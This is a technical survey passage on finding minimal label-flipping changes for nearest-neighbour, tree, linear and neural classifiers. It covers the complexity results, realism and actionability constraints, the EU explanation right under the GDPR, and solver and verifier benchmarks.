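A nearest-neighbour classifier stores labelled examples rather than rules or weights, and gives a new instance the majority label of the m stored points closest to it, where m is odd. How much computation it takes to find a smallest change depends on the distance that defines "closest" and how one measures the change.

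People often regard these classifiers as self-explanatory, because one can simply show the neighbours that determined the label. Barceló, Kozachinskiy and colleagues (2026), in *Explaining k-Nearest Neighbors*, argue that this helps little when each example has hundreds of features, since a similar case does not reveal which features mattered. They study how to find the nearest instance with the other label for three distances:

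- the ℓ2 distance, the ordinary straight-line distance, which is the square root of the sum of the squared differences;
- the ℓ1 distance, which is the sum of the absolute differences;
- the Hamming distance, for yes/no features.

All three versions measure the change to x with the same distance that the classifier uses to find neighbours. Only the Hamming version is therefore MCR, because Hamming distance counts the features that change. The other two minimise the total movement, however many features it involves.

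The definition also needs a rule for ties. A ball grows around an instance until it contains (m + 1)/2 stored points with the same label, and the instance gets that label. If both labels reach this number at the same moment, the instance gets label 1. An even m would cause far more ties. For example, if m = 2 and the stored points are the whole numbers on a line, with alternating labels, every position between two numbers has one neighbour of each label, so the rule would assign label 1 everywhere.

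### Straight-line distance

Suppose m = 1 and x has label 0. A new instance y gets label 1 if some stored point a with label 1 is at least as close to y as every stored point c with label 0. We can consider each a separately. For one pair a and c, the condition is |y − a|² ≤ |y − c|². Multiplying out gives |y|² on both sides, and cancelling it leaves

> 2(a − c) · y ≥ |a|² − |c|².

This inequality is linear in y, and its boundary is the plane halfway between a and c. The inequalities for all the points c together define a convex region, meaning that it contains the line segment between any two of its points. Finding the point of this region closest to x is a convex quadratic program, and Kozlov, Tarasov and Khachiyan gave a polynomial-time method for such programs in 1980. We solve one program for each a and keep the result closest to x.

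For example, let x = (0, 0) and a = (10, 2), and let the stored points with label 0 be (10, −1) and (−6, 2). The first point gives 6y2 ≥ 3, so y2 ≥ 0.5. The second gives 32y1 ≥ 64, so y1 ≥ 2. The nearest instance with label 1 is then (2, 0.5), about 2.06 away from x. Moving from x straight towards a reaches label 1 only at a distance of 2.55. Wang, Liu and colleagues (2019) point out in *Evaluating the Robustness of Nearest Neighbor Classifiers* that earlier work wrongly assumed the best change always lies on such a line, and that the error can be arbitrarily large.

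If x has label 1, the inequalities become strict, because ties go to label 1. The nearest boundary point then keeps the old label, but points just beyond it have the new one, so there may be no smallest change. The same programs still determine whether a flip exists within a given distance.

A large data set leads to many programs. For the MNIST collection of handwritten digits, each image has about 54,000 stored rivals with another label. Wang and colleagues avoid solving most of their programs with a simple lower bound. To become closer to a than to c, y has to reach at least the halfway plane, whose distance from x is

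> (|x − a|² − |x − c|²) / (2|a − c|).

If this exceeds the best change found so far, we can discard a. Sorting the rivals by distance and applying this test left an average of 2.53 programs to solve per image. The exact method took 177.5 seconds for 100 images. It found an average minimum change of 1.491, compared with 1.851 from moving straight towards a nearby rival.

### More neighbours

For m > 1, to get label 1, y needs a group of (m + 1)/2 stored points with label 1 that are at least as close to it as all but at most (m − 1)/2 of the points with label 0. Once we choose the group and the exceptions, the conditions are again linear inequalities, and we solve one quadratic program for each choice.

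With 500 stored points per label, there are 500 choices for m = 1, about 62 million for m = 3 and 2.6 × 10^12 for m = 5. The method takes time N^O(m) for N stored points, which is polynomial for any fixed m, but each increase in m makes the search much longer. *Robustness for Non-Parametric Classification* (2019) uses the same geometry, with one convex region for each set of m stored points, and proves that a search over the regions finds the nearest flip.

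Barceló and colleagues prove that the problem is W[1]-hard in m, so a method that keeps m out of the exponent is unlikely to exist. They reduce from the problem of finding a clique of q vertices in a graph where every vertex has the same number of edges, and set m = 2q − 1. In simplified form, the data set contains q copies of x with label 0 and one point with label 1 for each vertex. Every vertex point is at distance α from x. Two vertex points are α apart if an edge joins their vertices, and slightly further apart if not.

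To get label 1, y must be at least as close to q vertex points as to x. The more those q points spread out, the further y has to move. If they form a clique, moving α√(q/(2(q + 1))) is enough (about 0.61α for q = 3), and any other group of q points requires more. A flip therefore exists within that distance exactly when the graph has a clique of size q. (The full proof replaces the copies of x with distinct points very close to it.) The same reduction shows that the problem is NP-complete when m is part of the input.

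Wang and colleagues computed only bounds for larger m. On images of zeros and eights, their average lower and upper bounds were 2.27 and 2.49 for m = 1, but 2.18 and 3.79 for m = 9.

With more than two labels and m = 1, we can merge all the labels other than x's into one, so the method still runs in polynomial time. For larger m, the method's natural extension takes time exponential in the number of labels.

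### Yes/no features

If the features are yes/no, the quadratic programs no longer solve the problem, because the nearest point of a region may have values such as 0.5. Barceló and colleagues prove that MCR is NP-complete for every odd m by reducing from vertex cover. A path of four vertices shows how the reduction works for m = 1. Each vertex is a feature, and the reduction adds two more features, a helper and a marker.

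| Stored point | Vertices 1 to 4 | Helper | Marker | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Edge 1–2 | 1100 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge 2–3 | 0110 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Edge 3–4 | 0011 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Rival | 0000 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The instance x has all six features. It differs from each edge point in three features and from the rival in five, so it gets label 1. Switching off the helper and a set C of vertices gives a point that differs from the rival only in the vertices that are still on. This point differs from each edge point in the same number of features, plus two for each end of that edge in C. The rival is therefore strictly closest exactly when C contains at least one end of every edge.

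The smallest cover of the path is {2, 3}, so the minimum change is three flips, including the helper. For larger m, the proof adds more rivals and markers and uses a version of vertex cover in which (m − 1)/2 edges may remain uncovered.

The difficulty comes from having many stored points. With one point per label and m = 1, only the features on which the two points differ matter. Each useful flip moves y one step closer to one point and one step further from the other, so we only have to count how many flips are needed.

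A subset-minimal change is also easy to find for m = 1, because the greedy procedure can use a simple check for whether a set of features is contrastive. For each stored point with the other label, we copy its values for those features into x and see whether the label flips. If changing only these features can turn x into a point y with the other label, then copying the values of a, the stored point nearest to y, also flips the label. Each copied value that differs from y's brings y one step closer to a and at most one step closer to any other stored point, so a remains the nearest.

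For m ≥ 3, Barceló and colleagues prove that deciding whether *any* change flips the label can be NP-complete. As with neural networks, this rules out guaranteeing an approximation factor in polynomial time unless P = NP. Artelt and colleagues study nearest-neighbour models with yes/no features, using an objective that combines the size of the change with a penalty for missing the desired label. They prove that, unless P = NP, no polynomial-time method stays within a factor of 2^p(n) of the optimum for any polynomial p.

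### Turning a 4 into a 9

Barceló and colleagues give an example with black-and-white MNIST images of fours and nines. A classifier with m = 1 correctly labels a test image as a 4. The closest image that the classifier labels as a 9 differs from the test image in 13 of the 784 pixels, and those 13 correspond to key differences in the shape of the two digits. The altered image doesn't have to match a stored 9, as long as it is closer to some stored 9 than to every stored 4.

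The SAT encoding has one variable per pixel and one selector variable for each stored rival. A clause requires at least one selector to be true. If the selector for rival a is true, y must be closer to a than to every stored point c with the old label. Only the pixels on which a and c differ matter here, and y must agree with a on more than half of them. If a and c differ on 20 pixels, for example, y must agree with a on at least 11. A last constraint limits the number of flipped pixels to k, and the search for the smallest k proceeds as for other models.

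Each comparison is a cardinality constraint that applies only if its selector is true. With 500 stored points per label, there are 250,000 comparisons. If a and c typically differ on 175 features, the sequential counter described earlier would need about 15,000 extra variables per comparison, or nearly four billion in total. The encoding therefore uses cardinality-cadical, a solver that handles such constraints without translating them into clauses.

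The alternative is an integer quadratic program that minimizes the sum of (x_i − y_i)², which equals the number of flips when all values are 0 or 1. Its constraints compute the distance from y to the nearest stored point of each label and require the distance for the rival label to be smaller.

Barceló and colleagues compared the two approaches for m = 1 on random yes/no data with random labels, using a 2020 MacBook Pro with 16 GB of memory. They repeated each setting 30 times.

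| | SAT | Integer quadratic program |
|---|---|---|
| Solver | cardinality-cadical | Gurobi |
| Processor threads | 1 | 8 |
| Stored points | 300 to 900 | 500 to 2,000 |
| Features | Up to 350 | Up to 350 |

The integer program scaled significantly better, but the comparison was uneven because of the difference in threads. They also ran the ℓ2 method on greyscale MNIST images of up to 28 × 28 pixels with 250 to 1,000 stored points, repeating each setting five times. They report that explanations took less than two minutes for hundreds of features and thousands of points, even for the NP-hard problems. In closing, they more cautiously put the practical range at up to a thousand points.

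### Adding up absolute differences

Under the ℓ1 distance, the regions around stored points can lose the convex shape that makes the ℓ2 problem easy, as *Adversarial Training with Voronoi Constraints* (2019) notes for distances other than ℓ2. Suppose there is one stored point a with label 1 and one stored point c with label 0. Under ℓ2, moving a feature by one unit always changes the difference between the two squared distances by the same amount. Under ℓ1, moving a feature towards both points brings y closer to each at the same rate, so the difference between the distances stays the same, and only movement between c's value and a's value helps.

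Barceló and colleagues use this to encode a knapsack problem. Each item becomes a feature, and x is all zeros. For each feature, the coordinate of a is the item's weight, and the coordinate of c is slightly lower, by a gap proportional to the item's value. An item's value starts to count only after y has moved almost the item's whole weight along that feature. The label changes once the counted value reaches half of the total.

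For example, the three loan changes from the section on linear models have costs of 5, 4 and 4 and values of 7, 5 and 5, so a = (5, 4, 4) and c is about (4.5, 3.64, 3.64). Label 1 requires a value of at least 8.5. The smallest total movement that reaches it is about 7.89, by changing features 2 and 3. Changing feature 1 and one of the others takes at least 8.75. In general, finding the smallest movement is NP-complete, even with (m + 1)/2 stored points per label. The reduction relies on large numbers, as knapsack does.

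Contardo, Fukasawa and colleagues (2023) tested solvers for the ℓ1 problem in *Optimal counterfactual explanations for k-Nearest Neighbors using Mathematical Optimization and Constraint Programming*. They used samples from nine data sets, capped at 500 to 4,000 stored points, with m = 5, 15, 25 and 35. Once they have any instance with the desired label, they can discard stored points that are too far from x to be neighbours of any point closer to x than that instance. They then solve a smaller problem that omits some undesirable points and groups the desirable ones. If its solution also works for the full data set, it is optimal. If not, they restore the points that caused the failure and try again.

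With a limit of one hour per run, the geometric mean time fell from 780 seconds for the earlier integer program to 451 seconds for the best new method, counting each unfinished run as 3,600 seconds. The best method uses constraint programming, which searches over whole-number variables and rules out values that violate a constraint. It therefore requires rounding the features to a grid, which can exclude some solutions.

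### Counting changes and measuring movement

The polynomial-time result for ℓ2 does not carry over when distance is the number of changed features, even if the classifier stays the same. The triangle graph again serves as an example, with one real-valued feature per vertex. The classifier stores the point 111 with label 1 and, for each edge, a point with label 0 that has 0 at both ends of the edge and 1 elsewhere, which gives 001, 010 and 100. With m = 1 and the ℓ2 distance, the linear inequality for edge (u, v) simplifies to y_u + y_v ≥ 1.

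These are the same conditions as in the triangle network, and the construction works for any graph, so minimizing the number of changed features is NP-hard here too. However, a single quadratic program finds the smallest ℓ2 movement. From 000, that movement ends at (½, ½, ½), about 0.87 away. The point (1, 1, 0) changes the fewest features but is about 1.41 away.

For the ℓ1 classifier with two stored points, the smallest total movement is hard to find, but the minimum number of features to change is easy. Each feature contributes independently to the difference between the two distances, so the classifier is an additive model and the greedy method applies. In the loan example, no single feature supplies the 8.5 needed, but features 1 and 2 together supply 12, so the minimum is two. With many stored points, finding this minimum is NP-hard under ℓ1 as well, by the triangle construction.

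The distance used to measure the change can also differ from the one the classifier uses. Wang and colleagues show that if the classifier finds neighbours by ℓ2 distance, minimizing the total change or the largest change to any feature requires only linear programs. The table gives the computational complexity for m = 1.

| Distance used to find neighbours | Quantity to minimize | Cost |
|---|---|---|
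| ℓ2 | ℓ2 movement | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Total change, or largest change to one feature | Polynomial |
| ℓ2 | Number of changed features | NP-hard |
| ℓ1 | Total change | NP-complete, even with two stored points |
| ℓ1 | Number of changed features | Polynomial with two stored points, NP-hard in general |
| Hamming | Number of changed features | NP-complete |

A fast method for computing one of these quantities can be a poor guide to another. An applicant who asks for the fewest changes but receives the smallest ℓ2 movement may have to adjust every entry on the form slightly. The size of the smallest ℓ2 movement also doesn't give a useful lower bound on the number of changes, since a single real-valued feature may move a long way.

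## What if the change must be allowed or realistic?

The smallest change can be useless to the person who asks for it. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the judgment of the Court of Justice of the European Union in the Austrian credit dispute, records that an expert named date of birth, address and sex as examples of the data behind the score. If the smallest change is to have been born ten years earlier, the applicant can't act on it. Other smallest changes produce values that never occur together, or an input unlike any real one. *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* (2026) uses the usual terms for these problems. A change lacks "actionability" if it alters features that can't change, and it lacks "plausibility" if the result is unrealistic.

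A restriction only removes candidates, so the smallest change stays the same size or gets larger. If the restriction can be checked in polynomial time, MCR stays in NP, and the brute-force search for small budgets needs one extra check per candidate. But the fast methods for trees and linear models may no longer work, depending on the restriction.

### Fixed features

The bottom-up calculation for decision trees still works when some features are fixed, with a change to a fixed feature counting as infinity instead of 1. In the hollyhock example, fixing feature 2 of the instance 0000 raises the root's value from 2 to 3, and the nearest permitted hollyhock is 1011. Fixing feature 1 makes the root's value infinite, because every hollyhock has that feature and 0000 lacks it.

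For a linear model, we leave the fixed features out of the sorted list. The exchange argument still holds because the remaining flips all count equally; if they counted unequally, we could have a knapsack problem. In a neural network, we can absorb the fixed values into the first layer's constants, leaving a network with fewer inputs. In the MaxSAT encoding, we make each fixed feature's soft clause hard.

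Some features can change in only one direction. A person can gain a degree but not lose one, so that feature can change only for people without a degree. Age can only rise, so in a decision tree with thresholds we discard every leaf that requires an age below the person's current age.

For a decision tree, we can also apply the restriction afterwards. *On the Explanatory Power of Decision Trees* also shows how to compute the full list of a tree's subset-minimal contrastive sets in polynomial time. We drop the sets that contain a fixed feature and take the smallest one left. This can fail if we list only the *minimum* sets. For 0000, the only minimum set is {1, 2}, so someone who can't change feature 2 would wrongly conclude that no change helps, although changing features 1, 3 and 4 would flip the prediction.

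### Rules that link features

Cooper and Amgoud (2024), in *Abductive Explanations of Classifiers under Constraints*, distinguish rules that forbid a combination, such as "men cannot be pregnant", from dependencies, such as "if it rains, then the road is certainly wet". They study sufficient reasons, but one of their examples also shows how a constraint can affect MCR. A classifier returns 0 if feature 1 is present and 1 otherwise, and feature 1 never occurs without feature 2. Changing the label from 00 therefore takes two flips instead of one, because 10 is impossible. The constraint also makes the absence of feature 2 a sufficient reason for the label 1, although the classifier never tests that feature.

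Rules about which changes are allowed can make finding the smallest change NP-hard, even for a decision tree with a single test. Suppose a bank grants a loan to anyone who holds a certificate. To get the certificate, an applicant must have taken at least one course from each of three pairs: A and B, A and C, and B and C. Each requirement is a clause, such as "no certificate, or A, or B". For an applicant with no courses and no certificate, the smallest unrestricted change is to add the certificate, but this breaks the rules. The smallest permitted change adds three features, the certificate and two courses.

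If we replace the three pairs with the edges of any graph, the applicant has to find a smallest vertex cover of that graph. If the requirements can be arbitrary clauses, they can express any CNF formula, so deciding whether at least one permitted change leads to a loan is as hard as SAT.

The smallest change to x is still easy to find for a tree with yes/no features if each rule has only two literals, such as "if pregnant, then a woman", and x obeys the rules. For each leaf with the other label, we set the features tested on its path, then set any others that the rules force. If this leads to a contradiction, we discard the leaf. Otherwise we leave the remaining features as they are in x and count the changes. The result obeys every rule, because a rule that involves a feature we set is either satisfied by that feature's value or has forced its other feature to satisfy it, and the other rules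 involve only features that keep their values from x.

For example, suppose heart-shaped leaves only occur with large flowers, so feature 2 requires feature 3. Starting from 0000, reaching the decision tree's hollyhock leaf for features 1 and 2 now also requires feature 3, which gives 1110. Reaching the other hollyhock leaf still gives 1011. Both take three changes, so the minimum rises from 2 to 3.

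The same simple rules make MCR NP-hard for linear models. Suppose there are many certificates, each worth one point and requiring two particular courses. An applicant who starts with nothing and needs six points must add six certificates and at least four courses. Ten changes are enough only if there are four courses where every pair leads to a certificate. In general, this is the clique problem, with courses as vertices and certificates as edges.

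The problem also becomes hard for free decision diagrams with merged branches. Two-literal rules can force one feature to equal another, so a diagram can get around the ban on testing a feature twice by testing copies of it. We saw earlier that diagrams without this ban can represent any CNF formula. *Deriving Provably Correct Explanations for Decision Trees* studies the complexity of contrastive explanations for trees in more detail, in general and under several restrictions on the rules.

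Cooper and Amgoud reduce the computation needed for sufficient reasons by checking only a sample of instances, but the explanations are then no longer guaranteed to be consistent with each other. A similar approach for MCR is to search a data set for the nearest real case with the other label. This takes one pass and always returns a possible instance, but a closer one may exist outside the data.

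MCR counts every feature that differs, even if changing one feature also changes another with no extra effort. Avoiding this requires a causal model, and Artelt and colleagues found no complexity results for that version of the problem. They call this gap alarming because people already use such explanations in practice.

### Detectors of unrealistic inputs

Nobody can write down rules for what a realistic image looks like, so practical methods use a program to assess realism. *ACE* (2025), for example, scores each candidate against the existing data to detect outliers, and gives any it detects an infinite penalty.

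Amir, Bassan and Katz (2024), in *Hard to Explain*, add such a detector to the definition of MCR. The detector π is a second classifier that returns 1 for realistic inputs. The query now takes M, π, x and k, and it is as follows:

> Is there an instance y with d(x, y) ≤ k, M(y) ≠ M(x) and π(y) = 1?

Their example is a decision tree that distinguishes images of the digit 0 from images of the digit 1. A tree can handle this task, but recognizing whether an image shows either digit, instead of a cat or random dots, may take a deep neural network. A model that detects valid inputs can therefore be much more complex than the classifier.

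Amir and colleagues prove that if the detector is a network, the query is NP-complete even when the classifier is a tree or a linear model. To find the smallest change to an instance x that flips a network N, we can use a small tree as the classifier, one that returns 1 for x and 0 for everything else, so that every change flips its label. The detector is a network that accepts y exactly when N(y) ≠ N(x). The smallest realistic change for the tree is then the smallest change that flips N. This detector rejects x, which would be odd in practice, but we can make it accept x without affecting the answer.

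The table gives the cost of MCR for each combination of classifier and detector, with yes/no features.

| Classifier | No detector | Tree as detector | Linear model as detector | ReLU network as detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | Polynomial | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete |
| Linear model | Polynomial | Polynomial | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| ReLU network | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete | NP-complete |

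The problem stays easy when the classifier and the detector are both trees, because we can merge them into one tree, as with a small ensemble. If x has label 0, we attach a copy of the detector to every leaf labelled 1, so the combined tree returns 1 only for realistic instances with label 1. We then delete repeated tests and run the bottom-up calculation. If x has label 1, we do the same with the labels reversed. We can also combine two networks into one, so adding a network detector to a network classifier doesn't change the problem's complexity class.

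Amir and colleagues also state the result for two free diagrams, but their construction removes repeated tests one path at a time, which keeps the size polynomial only for trees. If branches merge, the query can be NP-complete. For example, the classifier can check a CNF formula in which every occurrence of a variable is a separate feature, while the detector tests the features in a different order and checks that all copies of each variable agree.

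Finding the smallest realistic change is hard for a linear classifier with a linear detector, for the same reason as for two linear models that vote together. In the earlier example with the numbers 4, 7 and 9 and the target 13, suppose the classifier returns 1 if the sum is at most 13, and the detector accepts an instance as realistic if the sum is at least 13. The instance 111 has the sum 20, so it is realistic and has label 0. A realistic instance with label 1 must have a sum of exactly 13, so the only answer is to switch off the feature for 7. As before, the problem is hard only when the numbers are large.

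If one of the two models is a tree and the other is linear, we can take each suitable leaf of the tree, set the features on its path, and apply the greedy method to the other features until the linear model gives the required output.

All these results assume that the detector is correct. Amir and colleagues note that real detectors only approximate the set of realistic inputs, so even an exact solver finds only the smallest change that the detector accepts as realistic.

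### The largest change that keeps the label

A person who has received a favourable decision may want to know how much their input could change without reversing it. *Even-if Explanations* (Alfano, Greco and colleagues, 2024) studies this query, introduced earlier as the maximum change allowed (MCA).

Their example is a hiring model with three binary features: a part-time job, a requested monthly salary below $5,000, and on-site work. It rejects only applicants who want both part-time work and at least $5,000. An applicant for full-time, on-site work at the lower salary is the instance 011, which the model accepts. The model also accepts 000, a full-time, remote job at the higher salary, and 110, a part-time, remote job at the lower one. Each differs from 011 in two features. Changing all three gives 100, which the model rejects, so the maximum number of features that can change while the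 model still accepts is 2.

Alfano and colleagues prove that MCA, like MCR, takes polynomial time for free diagrams and linear models and is NP-complete for ReLU networks. With yes/no features and two labels, there is a simple way to turn MCA into MCR, although they say they see no natural way to reduce one query to the other. Flipping all n features of x gives its opposite. An instance that differs from x in k features differs from the opposite in the other n − k. If the opposite has the same label as x, the maximum change is therefore n. Otherwise it is n minus the smallest change that flips the opposite's label. In the hiring example, the opposite of 011 is 100, which is one flip from acceptance, so the maximum is 3 − 1 = 2.

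### Preferences between answers

Several answers may have the same size, and Alfano and colleagues let the user rank them. The applicant above might prefer the higher salary to part-time work, which favours 000 over 110. A preference rule is a ranked list of feature values, sometimes with a condition such as "if the job is remote". One answer beats another of the same size if it does at least as well on every rule and better on at least one. In MCR, preferences never make a larger change beat a smaller one.

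Preferences don't affect whether an answer exists, so the paper's complexity table instead covers the task of checking whether a proposed answer is optimal. The complexity of this check is the same for MCR and MCA.

| Model | MCR and MCA | Checking a best answer, any set of rules | Checking a best answer, one list without a condition |
|---|---|---|---|
| Free diagrams | Polynomial | In coNP | Polynomial |
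| Linear models | Polynomial | In coNP | Polynomial |
| ReLU networks | NP-complete | coNP-complete | coNP-complete |

For networks, the check is hard even without preferences, because it includes showing that no smaller change flips the label. When the user gives a single list of preferences, the method for fixed features solves the easy cases. We require the first preference, recompute the size of the smallest change, and see whether it has grown. If it has, no smallest change satisfies that preference, and we try the next one.

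A reduction from SAT shows that general preferences make the check harder for linear models. The table doesn't show this for either linear models or diagrams, because "in coNP" is only an upper bound. In the reduction, a rule such as "if b and c are both absent, prefer a to d" is satisfied if a is present or the rule doesn't apply, which is exactly when the clause "a or b or c" holds. If a linear model returns 1 when at least half the features are present, every choice of half the features is a smallest change from the all-zero instance. Finding a choice that satisfies all the rules then amounts to solving a CNF formula. A plain decision tree has at most one nearest instance per leaf, so we can list them all and compare.

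### What EU law requires

The Austrian dispute concerned Article 15 of the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law. According to the Court of Justice of the European Union, a person affected by an automated decision may demand an explanation of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. Even a detailed description of every step doesn't satisfy this requirement.

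Only one paragraph of the judgment covers how far different data would have changed the result. Under that paragraph, the national court "could" find such information sufficient for profiling of this kind. This permits such an explanation but doesn't require one, and the formal ruling doesn't include it. The judgment also doesn't require the change in the data to be the smallest, or to be one that the person could carry out.

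Under the judgment, complexity can't release a firm from its duty to explain. A lender that uses a neural network so can't refuse to explain a decision on the grounds that MCR is NP-hard, but it may not need to solve MCR either. Artelt and colleagues suggest aiming for a change with reasonable properties instead of the best one, and the judgment doesn't rule that out.

The explanation must also describe the processing that actually took place. Dun & Bradstreet gave the customer information that suggested very good credit standing, but the actual profile led to the refusal, and the firm has to explain any such difference. A change computed on a simplified substitute for the real model would be hard to reconcile with this requirement. If the firm claims that some of the information is a trade secret, it must show that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which weighs the interests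 on both sides and decides how much the customer may see.

The main purpose of the right is to let people express their view of a decision and contest it, which differs from advising them on how to get a better result. Holding features such as sex fixed makes sense for advice, and *Axiomatic Foundations of Counterfactual Explanations* reports a definition under which an explanation is fair only if it doesn't refer to protected features. But if changing only the applicant's sex would have reversed the refusal, she needs to know that to contest it, and a query that holds sex fixed would never find that change.

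## How large are the models that solvers handle in practice?

Trained models are often much easier to solve than the worst cases in the hardness proofs. Solvers now find the smallest change for forests of hundreds of trees, usually within seconds. For image classifiers with a few thousand neurons, they can usually determine whether changing up to four pixels can flip the label. These limits come from experiments, so they depend on the hardware, the time limit and how the experimenters measured change.

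### Upper and lower bounds

Any instance with the other label gives an upper bound on the minimum change, whatever method found it. A lower bound requires a proof that no change within a given size flips the prediction, and only an exact solver or a verifier provides one. If a heuristic search finds no three-feature change that flips the prediction, one may still exist.

Integer and constraint programming solvers tighten upper and lower bounds on the minimum number of feature changes as they run. If such a solver stops early after finding that changing six features flips the prediction, with a lower bound of four, the minimum is four, five or six.

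Heuristics save time but don't give a lower bound on the size of the smallest change. Kantchelian, Tygar and Joseph (2015), in *Evasion and Hardening of Tree Ensemble Classifiers*, change whichever single feature pushes the ensemble's total furthest towards the other label, and repeat until the label flips. To avoid the slow process of running the whole ensemble on every possible new value, their program goes through each tree once and records which leaves a single change can reach. This greedy method can miss the smallest change, as it does for neural networks. Carreira-Perpiñán and Hada, in *Very Fast, Approximate Counterfactual Explanations for Decision Forests*, search only the regions of the input space that contain real data points, so their method misses the smallest change when the nearest flip lies in a region without data.

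### Tree ensembles

Kantchelian and colleagues also wrote an exact integer program and tested it on classifiers that distinguish handwritten twos from sixes in 784-pixel greyscale images. One classifier had 1,000 boosted trees of depth four, and another was a forest of 80 trees up to 22 levels deep. For each of 100 test images, the solver Gurobi found the smallest number of pixels that had to change to flip each classifier's prediction. The boosted trees have up to 16 leaves each, so there are up to 16^1000, or about 10^1204, ways to choose one leaf per tree, of which the solver evidently had to consider only a tiny fraction.

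Kantchelian and colleagues then trained a second boosted model to resist such changes. In each of 1,000 training rounds, they added images in which up to 28 altered pixels pushed the model towards the wrong label. The new model was as accurate as the first, but Gurobi had not finished a search after a day on a six-core processor, so for this model they reported the smallest prediction-flipping change found within an hour. They concluded that it resisted pixel changes better than every other model they tested, including a support vector machine for which they had only heuristic results. For both the new model and the support vector machine, the reported change is only an upper bound on the smallest one, so their true order could be different.

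Parmentier and Vidal made integer programs for forests much smaller by using one yes/no variable for each level of a tree instead of one for each leaf. On eight data sets with 5 to 57 features, searches took seconds for forests of 100 trees with a depth of at most five. Minimizing a weighted number of changes took slightly longer than minimizing a weighted distance. With 500 trees, every search finished within two minutes, while two earlier exact methods ran for more than five hours without finishing.

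*Optimal Counterfactual Search in Tree Ensembles* (Khouna, Emine and colleagues, 2026) is the broadest comparison so far. It tested four methods on ten data sets with 5 to 57 features: constraint programming, integer programming, MaxSAT and an older method that solves a series of satisfiability problems. Each search had eight processor threads and a 900-second limit. In the standard setting, with 100 trees of depth at most five, they ran 2,500 searches for each type of ensemble and minimized the total change across features. Constraint programming and integer programming each proved their answers optimal in more than 99% of cases.

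For forests whose trees contribute probabilities, the median time per data set, including problem setup, ranged from 1.4 to 11.6 seconds with constraint programming and from 5.8 to 61.9 seconds with integer programming. Excluding setup, the two methods were about equally fast, so a bank that prepares its model once and then answers many queries would gain little from switching to constraint programming.

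MaxSAT was fastest for forests in which each tree casts a single vote, because the solver only has to count votes. It was much slower than the alternatives when trees contribute probabilities, because the clauses then have to encode arithmetic. The survey *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026) gives the same ranking in almost the same words, so it adds little independent evidence.

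Khouna and colleagues tested MCR's own distance, the number of changed features, only on the standard forests with probabilities, where constraint programming beat integer programming on all ten data sets. They left MaxSAT out of this test because it had solved too few cases in time. Their comparison therefore doesn't show how fast MaxSAT minimizes the number of changes in the single-vote forests that suit it best.

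They also required results to be realistic, using a second forest of 100 random trees to identify outliers. This raised the share of optimal answers that were realistic from between 18% and 96%, depending on the data set, to 100%, but constraint programming took about 2 to 11 times as long.

Even a few seconds may be too slow for an interactive tool. *Counterfactual Maps* (2026) does most of the computation in advance by converting the ensemble into labelled boxes that partition the input space. An index then finds the nearest box with the other label, which gives an exact answer at interactive speed. As with merging a forest into one tree, this works only if the result is small enough to store.

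### How far heuristics are from the optimum

Parmentier and Vidal compared their exact method with feature tweaking, a heuristic that tries the changes required by the alternative paths in each tree. They ran both methods on the same 20 cases per data set, using forests of 100 trees. The ratio in the table is the heuristic's total distance over the 20 cases divided by the smallest possible total.

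| Data set | Features | Time per case, heuristic | Heuristic distance ÷ optimum | Time per case, exact |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 30 | 10.95 s | 1.4 | 0.52 s |
| COMPAS (pretrial bail) | 5 | 22.68 s | 4.5 | 0.52 s |
| German Credit | 9 | 16.26 s | 4.8 | 1.16 s |
| Credit Card Default | 14 | 29.44 s | 10.2 | 1.34 s |
| Adult (socio-economic data) | 11 | 3.03 s | 15.9 | 1.22 s |
| Online News | 47 | 10.05 s | 31.7 | 2.97 s |
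| Students Performance | 30 | No flip found | – | 1.10 s |
| Spambase | 57 | No flip found | – | 2.73 s |

The heuristic was slower than the exact method on every data set where it found a flip, so it had no advantage here. This is weak evidence about newer heuristics, which may be both faster and more accurate. The ratios come from sums over 20 cases, so they don't show whether everyone got somewhat inflated advice or a few people got very bad advice.

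The distances in this test are total changes across features, so the ratios don't apply directly to MCR, which counts a rise in income as one change whatever its size. Finding out how many unnecessary features heuristics change would require repeating the comparison with the number of changed features as the objective.

### Neural networks

The 2025 edition of the annual competition for neural network verifiers had eight teams, 16 regular benchmarks and nine extended ones (Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues, *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, 2025). Most verification work limits how far each input value may move and lets all of them move at once. Very little of it limits the number of changed pixels, according to *Boosting Few-Pixel Robustness Verification via Covering Verification Designs* (2024). Proofs that cover only small movements give no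 lower bound for MCR, because a single pixel may move further than they allow.

A few-pixel verifier has to rule out every flip that changes at most k pixels, where each changed pixel can take any shade. It uses a linear function that never exceeds the network's margin, which is the score of the current label minus the score of a rival. The greedy method for linear models immediately finds the function's lowest value by changing the k pixels that can lower it most. If that value is above 0, no change to k or fewer pixels can make the rival win, so the verifier doesn't need to try the trillions of pixel sets that brute force would for k = 5.

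*Tight Robustness Certification Through the Convex Hull of $\ell_0$ Attacks* (Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen, 2025) illustrates the calculation with three inputs between −1 and 1. At (−0.3, 0, 0.65), the function 2y1 − 3y2 + 7y3 equals 3.95. Changing y1 alone can lower it by at most 1.4, y2 by 3 and y3 by 11.55. If two inputs may change, the lowest possible value is therefore 3.95 − 3 − 11.55 = −10.6, compared with −12 if all three may change. In the paper's small example network, using −10.6 instead of −12 is enough to prove that the network's output stays positive.

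In larger networks, the linear function may lie so far below the true margin that the test fails even for one pixel. In one small convolutional network for digits, changing a single pixel could not flip the label of 95 test images, but these bounds alone proved this for only 36 of them. In the largest network, they proved it for none of the 94 such images.

The bounds are tighter when only some of the pixels may change. The verifier therefore chooses sets of pixels so that any k pixels lie together in at least one set. For example, the sets {1, 3, 7}, {1, 3, 8} and {3, 7, 8} cover all six pairs of the pixels 1, 3, 7 and 8. Large sets save far more work, since a single proof for a set of 200 pixels covers about 2.5 billion choices of five. If the proof fails, the verifier splits the set into smaller ones and tries again. Once a set has only k pixels left, the verifier uses an integer program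 to decide whether changing them can flip the prediction.

Earlier verifiers let all the pixels in a given set change at once. Shapira and Drachsler-Cohen allow only k of them to change, which made the search 1.24 to 7.07 times as fast on their hardest benchmarks. They used eight graphics processors and allowed up to five hours per image.

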